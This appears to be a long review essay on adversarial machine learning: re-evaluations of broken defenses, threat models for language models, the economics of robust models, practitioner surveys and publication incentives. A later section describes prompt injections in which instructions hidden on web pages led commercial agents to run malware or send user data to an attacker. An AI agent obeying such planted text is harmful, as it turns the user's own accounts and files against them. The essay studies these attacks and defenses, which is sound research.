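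The paper's own results were enough to show that its white-box test had missed something. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a competent white-box test should never leave a model with higher accuracy than a black-box test does. Yet the white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, while images prepared on a different model reduced it to 67%.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses that authors tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team chose thirteen defenses to attack, covering a variety of ideas and taking only one whenever two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They reported on every defense they chose and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures, in most cases to that of an undefended model.

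The team needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried. The designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. When the team sent them the results, all but one group replied, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

The team picked its thirteen defenses for variety, so breaking all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. The 2018 result comes closer, since it covers every defense of its type at a major conference. Security conferences have published similar mistakes. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini discusses a defense from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy whose model seemed to become more accurate under its authors' attack. He changed one character in the attack code, and accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 92%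 on ordinary images. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that stronger adaptive attacks also got past defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

These breaks show that researchers are poor judges of their own defenses, though none proves that a real attacker would have beaten a real product. Outsiders could correct the researchers because the papers had stated exactly what the attacker was allowed to do. A defense that relied on what an unspecified attacker didn't know would have been much harder to check.

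### Carlini's three aims

Carlini helped to carry out both the 2018 and the 2020 re-evaluations, but he has become pessimistic about solving the worst case. Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, lists three things that researchers might want to improve:

- general-purpose robustness
- robustness against worst-case attacks
- robustness against practical attacks

In his slides, he compares the field with image generation, which advanced enormously between 2014 and 2022, and with cryptography. He writes that AES, a widely used cipher, was "basically perfect" within six years, whereas researchers had worked on adversarial examples for longer and were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

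He does credit the field with learning how to evaluate defenses properly, "if you try hard". The result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But he also asks "Who even is the adversary here?", and on his final list of aims, only practical attacks have a note beside them, which reads "we still have a chance!"

He had modest hopes for the third. One of his examples is a 2019 defense that answers several queries before it identifies the sender as an attacker, though he adds that he doesn't believe it works. He wanted more attacks and defenses on practical systems, as the critics do.

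The comparison with AES is a little unfair, because cryptographers work to a much stricter standard on a much better defined problem. Carlini made this point himself in 2019. Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, credits the researcher David Evans with the following figures for how often an attack may succeed:

| Field | Acceptable success rate | Rate that counts as a break |
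|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Systems security | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹, or one in two | 2⁰, or every time |

The 47% accuracy that remained after the 2018 re-evaluation would be a complete failure by the standards of the other two fields. Carlini concluded that machine learning was where cryptography had been before Shannon. That weakens the appeal to Kerckhoffs somewhat. Cryptographers can assume that the enemy knows the system because they have ciphers that remain secure even then, but nobody has yet built an image classifier with the same property.

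### Language models and the missing standard

A worst-case test needs a defined set of attacks and a definition of success. Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has neither. In some papers, the attacker may retrain the model or remove parts of it as well as write any prompt. It is also unclear which outputs should count as successes. If a user types a harmful sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text, but the attack reveals nothing new.

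Using another language model as the judge creates further problems. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool both the judge and the target, so a strong attack can look weak. If a defense filters outputs with the same judge that later scores it, its score will be perfect by construction.

The search for the worst case is also less reliable for language models than for images. With images, a gradient-based attack finds damaging inputs better than people do. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people still did better than automated methods at attacking language models, so a "worst-case" result was only the worst that the testers thought of. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier works, but he doubts that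 anyone could do the same for a language model.

Even a sound result may be impossible to repeat, because companies update closed models without announcing it and often patch them against newly published attacks. To score a membership inference attack, a researcher needs records that were certainly not in the training data, but a model may know the plot of a Harry Potter book from reviews and fan discussions without having been trained on the book itself.

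Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has simply moved from artificial problems to real ones, which were bound to be messier. They also consider the view that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model should never explain how to build a bomb. They answer that such a rule is hard to define and harder to check, because a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

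They recommend separating two kinds of paper. Papers about real-world security can demonstrate a serious danger without precisely defining harm. Papers that aim at scientific understanding should choose narrow, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress, as they could with the pixel bound for images. The critics make a similar proposal, that authors should say whether they are describing a research problem or a threat.

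### Overfitting to a toy problem

The pixel bound is also the best argument against following that advice. Researchers have spent more than a decade on attacks that stay within it, and the resulting defenses do poorly against other kinds of change, as the 3.30% figure suggests. In his 2021 slides, Carlini marks many more adversarial machine learning papers as solving known problems than as identifying new ones.

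Progress on the toy problem has also slowed. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* includes a chart of the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In 2020 the trend looked roughly linear, and Carlini thought it might continue to about 90%. Over the next four years, accuracy leveled off. He suggests the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker knows the entire model and can change any pixel.

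Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who can't solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving a vaguer one. That is true if the vaguer problem includes the limited one, but it may not. A company can block accounts, filter outputs or require a person's approval, none of which helps a bare image classifier in the standard experiment. Carlini himself advises AI alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first, because otherwise "you're going to lose."

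A better justification for the toy problem is what it taught researchers about testing. With image classifiers, they could expose a mistaken claim quickly and beyond dispute, and they learned that a defense must be tested against attacks designed for it. Researchers have applied that lesson to language models, though there is no equivalent of the pixel bound there. The case for another defense that gains a few points under the same bound is weaker, unless the defense also helps explain why models fail.

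### Defenses against attackers who know less

Supporters of worst-case testing sometimes dismiss weaker attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and calls resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum. Athalye and colleagues would always assume that the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it.

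*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) questions the assumption behind this position. Modern cryptographers accept that attackers have limited computing power but still treat them as "omnipotent" programmers who will find any attack that exists. Real attackers also have limited skill, and the paper explores whether a defender can gain some security by observing their methods and adapting. This advantage may not last, since one skilled person can publish a tool for everyone else to use.

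*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) shows what a defender can gain by assuming a weaker attacker. The attacker relies on transfer from public models, doesn't have the target's weights or training data, and can't train a model or send the target a long series of queries. The defender enforces some of these limits through measures such as keeping the weights secret and restricting queries.

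PubDef trains the target model on attacks prepared against a few varied public models. The researchers tested it with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, and scored it against the most damaging combination. On ImageNet, the defended model kept 62% accuracy under attack, compared with 36% for the best model trained to resist white-box attacks. On ordinary images, it reached 78%, close to the 80% of an undefended model, while the white-box defense reached 63%.

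A defense that fully stopped a stronger attacker would also stop weaker ones, but existing defenses work only partly, and training for the stronger attacker made this defense worse both on ordinary images and against the weaker attacker. A company that can keep its weights secret has good reason to prefer PubDef.

PubDef also follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than its limited attacker suggests. The team assumed that the attacker knows the defender's strategy and picks the best attack in response. The attacker doesn't have the weights, which are expensive for the owner to replace and which an outsider may be able to approximate through queries. The weights could stay secret for years in a malware filter or a login check, where a failed attempt may expose the attacker at once, but an owner who plans to release a model can keep its weights secret only until the release date.

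## The case that most deployments do not need robust models

PubDef lowered its image classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by two percentage points, and the white-box defense lowered it by 17. A company that accepts either loss gives its honest customers less accurate results so that it loses less to attackers. That makes sense only if attacks are common or expensive enough. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, meaning models that an adversary can't easily subvert. Their main readers are managers and engineers who decide what to deploy.

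Those who argue that most deployments do not need robust models point to two drawbacks of robust training. It can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to estimates from 2018, and a company that retrains every quarter needs the extra computation each time. The resulting model is also usually less accurate, because it does not use the weak correlations that help ordinary models predict but that an attacker can exploit.

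### The break-even point

Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, and that a share p of everything submitted to it is an attack. A robust model would be less accurate by z. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary errors. The two models then cost the same per prediction when

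cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

The ordinary errors that both models make cancel out, which leaves

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is what the company saves on attacks that now fail, and the right side is what it pays for extra mistakes on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

The simplified equation in the paper and its 2023 preprint is missing a factor of z, but the example that follows it is correct. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and both kinds of error cost the same, z is 0.0095, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, z rises to about 0.48, and a robust model that got half of all ordinary inputs wrong would still cost less overall.

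The following table gives the largest acceptable loss, in percentage points, for a model with 95% accuracy.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack error costs 10 times as much | Attack error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

The paper assumes in its example that honest mistakes and fraud cost the same, but calls this assumption unrealistic. Someone who gets a loan through an honest mistake may return the money, or a court may make them. A fraudster may already have moved the money abroad, so fraud can cost the lender orders of magnitude more.

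In another respect, the equation overstates the value of robust models, because it assumes they are as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. The white-box defense in the PubDef experiments classified 63% of ordinary images correctly but only 36% of attacked ones. With the measured 36% in place of A − z, and a successful attack costing the same as an ordinary error, that defense is worthwhile only if attacks make up about 32% of all inputs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much, about one attack in 210 inputs is enough. PubDef needs attacks to make up about 3% of inputs at equal costs, or one in 3,100 at the higher ratio.

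Training costs make robust models even harder to justify. If robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model makes 100 million predictions, the added cost is one cent per prediction. With A = 0.95, p = 0.01, equal error costs and an accuracy loss of half a point, the robust model is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $2.22. With one million predictions, that threshold rises to $222, so a defense that is worthwhile for a large service may be a waste of money for a small company.

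Raff and colleagues conclude from their model that most companies should not build robust models. They add that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their equation implies the reverse. The robust version of a more accurate model also resists more attacks, so the acceptable loss grows with the ordinary model's accuracy.

### How likely is an attack?

The equation says nothing about the size of p. Raff and colleagues fill the gap with their own judgment of what an average company faces, which they give in words such as "low" and "medium". They then sort the attacks like this:

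| Attack | Attacker has query access or partial knowledge | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its training data | Solvable without a robust model | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |

Proponents of this view call white-box attacks impractical because an attacker with the access they require usually has an easier option. An intruder who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. A malware author can disguise a program's contents with a standard "packing" tool, without using machine learning.

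Proponents cite experiments in which realistic gaps in an attacker's knowledge cut the attack success rate from 100% to 33% or less. However, 2025 tests of transfer attacks on 181 models are evidence against this argument.

They also doubt that anyone would bother to steal a model, since a copy is never better than the original and a competitor could build its own. But theft is easier to explain if a rival can train a model much more cheaply on someone else's outputs, as the leak of OpenAI's reasoning traces might have allowed.

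### Changing the product instead of the model

Much of the paper's practical advice concerns measures outside the model. To prevent poisoning, a company can cryptographically sign each training example together with its label. Changing either one later invalidates the signature, and the company can return to the last good copy. An attacker then has to corrupt the example before the company collects it, which a signature can't detect, or get a job as a labeler and mislabel data without anyone noticing. Having several people label each item makes undetected mislabeling harder.

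Raff and colleagues recommend defending against attacks that extract training data with differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one record. They also suggest merging rare categories into a single "other", because unusual records are the hardest to hide. They would keep the trusted archive offline and put hidden marks in the working copy so that the owner can recognize stolen data.

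They have several suggestions for evasion:

- Require a credit card or a security key before anyone can query the model.
- Add handwritten rules that an attacker can't easily get around.
- Retrain the model regularly, so that an attack built on the old version may stop working.
- Look for customers whose behavior makes no sense, such as a user of a translation service who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs that don't include French.
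- Check a random sample of predictions by hand.

The last of these also gives an upper limit on p. If a company examines n random predictions and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean checks, that limit is about one in 1,000. By the table above, this is low enough to reject a defense that lowers accuracy by one point if an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, but not if it costs 100 times as much. The method assumes that the checkers recognize attacks.

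Anderson (2021) reached a similar view in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* after a red-team operation at Microsoft. He reports that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that such measures can annoy users and create work for developers, but don't apply their break-even test to these measures. They should, because a sign-up rule that turns away 2% of honest customers does much the same harm as a defense that misreads 2% more of their inputs.

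### What practitioners say

Many companies already gave adversarial robustness low priority. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Only six organizations were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

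Ten organizations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. But Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic.

Konstantin Berlin of Sophos gave an economic reason for treating adversarial attacks as a low priority. He wrote that many attacks that are more common already get past detectors, so "why prioritize this one?" Apruzzese and colleagues quote him as evidence that economics drives security decisions. Sophos deals with real attacks every day, so his ranking deserves some weight, at least for malware.

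Other practitioners may rank the threat low because they have never heard of it. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 people who worked with machine learning. About 65% called securing their models important or very important, yet 24% had heard of none of the four attacks in the questionnaire. The title quotes one participant, who explained that the systems were mainly for research and not for production. Apruzzese and colleagues overstate this by attributing the remark to "many ML developers".

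Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021). Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four said security was somebody else's responsibility, such as the client's. Nine believed they already had techniques that worked as defenses. Some of these, such as having a person check the data, served other purposes but may also have made attacks harder.

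*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a questionnaire answered by 139 practitioners. It found that 17.2% thought an attack within a year was likely or very likely, while 49.6% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. People who dismissed an attack mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach the data, that the attack didn't fit their product, or that nobody would gain from it. These are sensible reasons, since access and gain largely determine how likely an attack is.

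But some participants misunderstood the attacks they were dismissing. Five rejected evasion by pointing to the quality of their training data, which an evasion attack doesn't alter. Those who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more worried about the individual attacks, although Grosse and colleagues couldn't tell whether knowledge caused the worry or the other way round.

Companies also have little data to settle the matter. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards. A company that doesn't look for attacks can't tell whether p is zero or 1%. Mink and colleagues also found that machine learning and security teams rarely talked to each other and that nobody was clearly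 responsible for defending the model. A missing defense is therefore poor evidence that anyone weighed the risk and accepted it.

Newer studies don't show whether opinion has changed much. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. They had only 12 participants, some recruited at a conference in 2023. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) included a question about adversarial AI in a survey that drew 14 complete responses. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on 25 interviews, but it is about how security teams use language models.

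*AI Security Priorities* cites broader figures from the World Economic Forum. In 2025, 66% of organizations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Most organizations therefore could not estimate p or cₐ for the tools they were buying.

### Attackers respond to success

The break-even equation treats p as fixed, but attackers do more of what works. One participant told Grosse and colleagues that users had tried different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, and then shared what they learned so others could get past the models.

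Suppose attacks make up one input in 10,000 when a company does its calculation, and one in 100 a year later, after an attack method has spread. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.09 points to 8.7. The company might now want the robust model it rejected, but building one takes time. A robust model might also have discouraged attackers from the start, a benefit the equation leaves out, although blocking accounts or checking customers could discourage them too.

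The risk also depends on how many companies use the same model. Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 to find a flaw and makes $100 each time they use it. They need 500 successes to recover the cost. A small company with its own model may never offer that many chances, but thousands of companies using the same model easily could. A company that buys a popular model therefore can't judge its risk only by how attractive a target it is on its own. The losses may also arrive together, which an average cost per prediction doesn't show.

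Regular retraining limits how long a flaw stays useful. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every quarter but admit that this is slow. An attacker who finds a flaw in the first week can use it for another twelve weeks, and the flaw may carry over to the retrained model.

### Agents that can be hijacked

A spam filter that makes a mistake lets one bad message through, but an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks using a person's accounts and files, can do much more damage. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) lists successful attacks demonstrated on commercial agents. Instructions hidden on a web page could make Anthropic's Claude Computer Use download and run malware, and a similar attack made Perplexity's Comet send user data to an attacker's server. If a hijacked agent harms its user 1,000 times as much as an ordinary mistake does, one attack in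 10,000 inputs would justify giving up 8.6 points of accuracy.

Demonstrations show what harm an error can do, but not how often attackers cause one. Some evidence on frequency comes from *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), which reports that Microsoft's security response team describes prompt injection through outside material as one of the most common techniques in real incidents. That weakens the argument that attacks are too rare to matter, at least for companies that deploy agents.

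Those companies need not wait for a robust model. Stronger adaptive attacks have already beaten defenses against prompt injection, so there may be no reliable defense to buy. Microsoft instead recommends several layers of protection, including keeping untrusted text separate and using fixed rules to block outgoing data. A rule that stops an agent from sending files to unknown servers still works even if the model follows an injected instruction, but users will have to accept that it also blocks some legitimate tasks.

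### Who should still pay for robustness

Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer attackers a large reward, and for successful companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They advise these organizations to first list the attacks that each of their models could face, then build robust versions of the models at highest risk. They also advise changing the process around the model wherever that reduces the danger.

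In the paper's review of supposedly real-world cases, robust methods seemed most useful after a data theft, or when a company ships its model to users who can take it apart. The PDF detector vendor that installs its weights on customers' computers is in the second situation, and so is anyone who releases an open-weight model. For these companies, the label "impractical" for white-box attacks is wrong, though the paper says its labels describe only the average company.

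Raff and colleagues also expect that as companies fix their ordinary security problems, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest ones left, so they want robustness to be at least part of a company's long-term plans. Yet they defend laboratory research on attacks and defenses only as basic science about what models learn, and say it is not a good way to improve deployed products. These views are hard to reconcile, because a company that postpones robustness will one day need a method that works, and much of the work toward one is being done in that research.

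## How publication rewards shape what is studied

A company that puts off work on robustness until it needs it will have to use whatever defenses researchers have developed by then. What researchers develop depends partly on what conferences accept, because their jobs can depend on publishing. Some people in the field think publication rewards explain the gap between research and practice better than any single assumption about attackers. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards researchers more for finding vulnerabilities than for fixing them. Zhang wants better incentives for work on defenses, not fewer attack papers.

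### One success against all comers

An attack paper claims that something can happen, and a defense paper claims that it can't. Let S again be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and p(a, D) the share of attempts in which attack a beats defense D. Let t be the highest share that the defender can tolerate. The two claims are then

attack paper: p(a, D) > t for at least one a in S

defense paper: p(a, D) ≤ t for every a in S.

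A single experiment can show that an attack works, but only a mathematical proof can show that a defense does, because experiments cannot rule out attacks that no one has tried.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traces this asymmetry across computer security. A failure shows that a system is insecure, but a system that hasn't failed may still be insecure. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither proves the password secure nor refutes anyone who calls it insecure. Security advice tends to pile up because a new attack can justify another countermeasure, but no observation can show that an old one was unnecessary. The same could happen in peer review, as each new attack becomes another test that the next defense must pass.

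The asymmetry would tilt the literature even if every reviewer were fair. Suppose that an attack has a 10% chance of working on any given model. A researcher who tries it on ten models has about a 65% chance of at least one success to write up. Now suppose that a defense has a 90% chance of surviving any given attack. Its chance of surviving ten is only about 35%. (Both figures assume that the trials are independent, which real ones seldom are.)

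Some of the extra strictness toward defenses is deserved, because many published defenses later failed against adaptive attacks. But authors also risk having their defense broken after publication, and Zhang suspects that this risk affects prestige. Researchers treat an attack as a discovery about how models behave, which stays valuable after the flaw is fixed, while they treat a defense as a temporary repair. Defenses can also interfere with one another. A defense that makes a model more robust may make it leak more private data, so reviewers can reasonably ask about privacy too.

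### What counts as new

Researchers who study attacks get new targets whenever a company releases a model. Zhang argues that this makes novelty easier to achieve in attack papers, which can apply a known technique to a new target. For example, the release of the GPT models led to a surge of papers on membership inference against language models, many of them with weak tests. A researcher who proposes a defense can also choose a new target, but still has to show that the defense withstands attackers who adapt to it.

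Security reviewers care a great deal about novelty. Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, interviewed 21 people who had served on the program committees that review and select papers for leading security conferences. Asked how they evaluate a paper, 19 mentioned novelty, nine mentioned correctness and three mentioned practicality. The question was open-ended, so a reviewer may have left out correctness because it seemed too obvious to mention. The twelve who left it out presumably still reject papers they know to be wrong. This explanation is less plausible for practicality, since many accepted papers are impractical.

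The interviewees used "novelty" for new problems, solutions, insights and methods, and one included new attacks. Those definitions don't exclude defenses, but rewarding novelty may discourage realism more than it discourages defenses. According to the critics who want realistic threat models, real attackers prefer simple and familiar methods. A paper showing that a familiar trick works on another product would describe a likely attack but offer little novelty. An elaborate method that needs unusual access would be more novel but less likely to be used. A preference for novelty could therefore widen the gap between papers and practice even if reviewers treated attacks and defenses alike.

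### A nurse with the detector's weights

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, accuse reviewers of holding defenses to a stricter standard than attacks. They say that because defenses have been broken repeatedly, reviewers suspect every new one of insufficient testing, even without evidence of a flaw. Authors can rarely run enough extra experiments in the short response period, so reviewers reject the paper, and researchers lose interest in improving defenses. The team says reviewers are much more lenient with attacks and let authors assume access that a real attacker would struggle to get.

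Eykholt and colleagues give the example of an attack paper from the 2023 USENIX Security Symposium. In it, a hospital uses a model to flag suspicious requests for patient records. A nurse or doctor who wants to read a record without being caught makes a series of other requests to cover for the real one. The paper assumes this person has full access to the detection model. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get that access, since the IT department would normally run the detector, and how the nurse would hide such an odd request. Someone in IT could help, but that person could also bypass the detector altogether.

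The paper also tested an attacker who knew only part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of an average week's log is about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140 requests. This comparison is rough, because one patient can generate several requests and staff also see some of what their colleagues do. Even so, a nurse seems unlikely to know of anywhere near 24,700.

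Eykholt and colleagues say that the paper is typical, but one example can't show how often reviewers overlook such assumptions. Interviews by Soneji and colleagues suggest that some reviewers object to them. Participants named 52 "red flags" that can get a paper rejected, including a missing attack model, tests under favorable conditions and a lack of real-world applicability. They named only 16 criteria for evaluating a paper, and described those more vaguely. Two participants said that fierce competition encourages reviewers to look for reasons to reject. That habit would hurt defense papers more than attack papers, since a claim about every attack gives reviewers more to criticize. However, the interviews covered security papers in general and don't test this.

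On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Columbia University computer scientist Simha Sethumadhavan caricatures the harshest kind of reviewer as "Rev. B". This reviewer rejects defenses against attacks not yet known as premature, defenses that can't stop the strongest attackers as too weak, and defenses with any weakness as not worth publishing. Sethumadhavan answers that people judge an energy-saving chip against the best existing chip rather than the theoretical limit, and that reviewers could judge defenses the same way. He reports having seen only "shades" of Rev. B after serving on nearly twenty committees in computer architecture and security.

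### What companies keep to themselves

Academics can often demonstrate an attack with modest resources. Zhang cites work in which researchers recovered a neural network by measuring physical signals from the hardware running it, using laboratory setups and off-the-shelf equipment. Preventing this attack may require redesigning the hardware, and a university group can't put a redesigned chip into a company's products.

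Companies have little reason to describe their protections in public. One of the SoK papers that Zhang reviewed examined ways to extract models from phones and other devices. For several of these methods, its authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions", which could mean that none existed or that nobody had published them. Part of the apparent shortage of defenses may therefore be due to companies not publishing them. If so, better academic rewards would not help much, because a company's engineers don't need a conference paper to justify their work.

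### Counting the papers

To measure the imbalance, Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 SoK papers on AI security and privacy into attacks and defenses. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The cited papers from security venues included 189 attacks and 90 defenses (2.10 to 1), while those from AI venues included 332 attacks and 297 defenses (1.12 to 1). The ratio varied considerably between individual conferences.

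| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Security and Privacy | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
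| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

Zhang infers that security research has a general norm in favor of attacks, while AI conferences outside computer vision are more open to defenses. The highest attack-to-defense ratios probably come from very few papers. A ratio of exactly 17, for instance, could come from 17 attack papers and one defense paper.

The total also depends heavily on which SoKs it includes. One on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers. Another on certified robustness, a type of defense, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Zhang's table of the 16 SoKs can be used to check how much each one affects the total. Except in the first row, the figures below count a paper once for every SoK that cites it.

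| Papers counted | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 SoKs, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 SoKs, duplicates included | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the black-box SoK | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the certified-robustness SoK | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks outnumber defenses in every row, so we can be fairly confident that the SoKs favor attacks overall. Twelve of the 16 SoKs cite more attacks than defenses (Zhang reports eleven in the text), and the median SoK cites about 1.8 attacks for each defense. The size of the imbalance is much less certain, because a single SoK can move the ratio from 1.40 to 1.10 or 1.92.

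The certified-robustness SoK may also explain much of the difference between security and AI venues. Certified robustness is mainly a machine learning topic, so many of the SoK's 162 defense papers probably appeared at AI conferences. Removing 100 defense papers from the AI total would raise the AI ratio from 1.12 to about 1.69, much closer to the 2.10 at security venues. The difference would then be due more to which SoKs are in the sample than to the reviewers at either kind of conference.

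Another SoK covers tools for avoiding facial recognition. Zhang counts these tools as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, though someone trying not to be tracked would call them defenses. Swapping the two labels for that SoK lowers the total ratio from 1.40 to 1.26.

Zhang also reports an average ratio of 2.15 attack papers to each defense paper in a further group of surveys. Zhang mentions 21 surveys in the text, but the table lists 24, and the average omits one that cites 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defenses and another of the same size cites twice as many defenses as attacks, the average is 1.25, even though together they cite equal numbers of each. The 16 surveys that report both numbers cite 641 attack papers and 442 defense papers in total, or 1.45 to 1. The survey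 that contributes the most, with 110 attack papers, is about deepfakes, which are mostly used to deceive people, not models.

### The rest of security research

Any count of cited papers reflects what survey authors chose to cite. Apruzzese and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting every relevant paper from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 24 of the 88 papers were about defenses, so attack papers outnumbered them by more than 2.5 to 1. This supports Zhang's figures for security venues and is better evidence, because papers were counted whether or not anyone had cited them.

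However, *Who Shares What?* (Walter, Sauerwein and Woods, 2024) found more defensive than offensive work overall at the same four academic conferences. The study classified 9,728 abstracts from ten academic and industry conferences held between 2014 and 2022. Only DEFCON, a conference for hackers, had more offensive talks (64%) than defensive ones (15%). GPT-3.5 classified the abstracts using a one-line prompt, and its labels matched human labels on 92.4% of the 264 abstracts that the team checked.

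Security committees accept more defenses than attacks overall, but far more attacks than defenses when the subject is machine learning, so Zhang is probably wrong that there is a general norm in favor of attacks. Perhaps committees distrust machine learning defenses because so many have failed, or perhaps good ones are harder to build. Authors may also send these defenses to NeurIPS or ICML instead, where a new way of training a robust model counts as a contribution to machine learning but a new defense for web browsers doesn't.

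Near parity between attacks and defenses at machine learning conferences isn't necessarily a good sign either. Those conferences accepted the defenses that other researchers later broke in the large re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020. Their reviewers may have been more open to defenses partly because they checked them less thoroughly.

### Jailbreaks as a competition

Rewards can also distort research on attacks. In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando compares work on jailbreaks to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for the highest score at classifying photographs. In the typical paper he describes, researchers modify a known method, test it on models already known to be vulnerable and report a 5% higher success rate. He points out that researchers still test models with one of the original automated attacks rather than its slightly better successors, which suggests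 that the improvements don't matter much.

Rando thinks a jailbreak paper at a main conference should find a new kind of vulnerability, preferably in a model or defense that is supposed to be robust. He sees little value in slightly changing an attack after a company has blocked the original, since everyone knows that these patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He also welcomes work on new products and new kinds of input. Such work is close to the easy novelty Zhang complains about, because every new product is a new target. The two views are compatible only if reviewers ask what researchers learned from the new target that they couldn't have learned from earlier ones.

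Rando wants to keep the standard for defenses high, while Eykholt and colleagues want reviewers to accept imperfect ones. Either a higher bar for attacks or a lower one for defenses would reduce the share of attack papers in the literature. Whether a partial defense is worth publishing depends on what its authors claim. A claim that a defense will stop most casual attackers can be true even if an expert breaks it in an afternoon.

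Rando also records three replies from colleagues:

- Researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers have to help. He agrees, but thinks essays like his can still prompt people to reflect before they start a project.
- Incremental work brings people into the field and builds up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather have those people on more promising problems.
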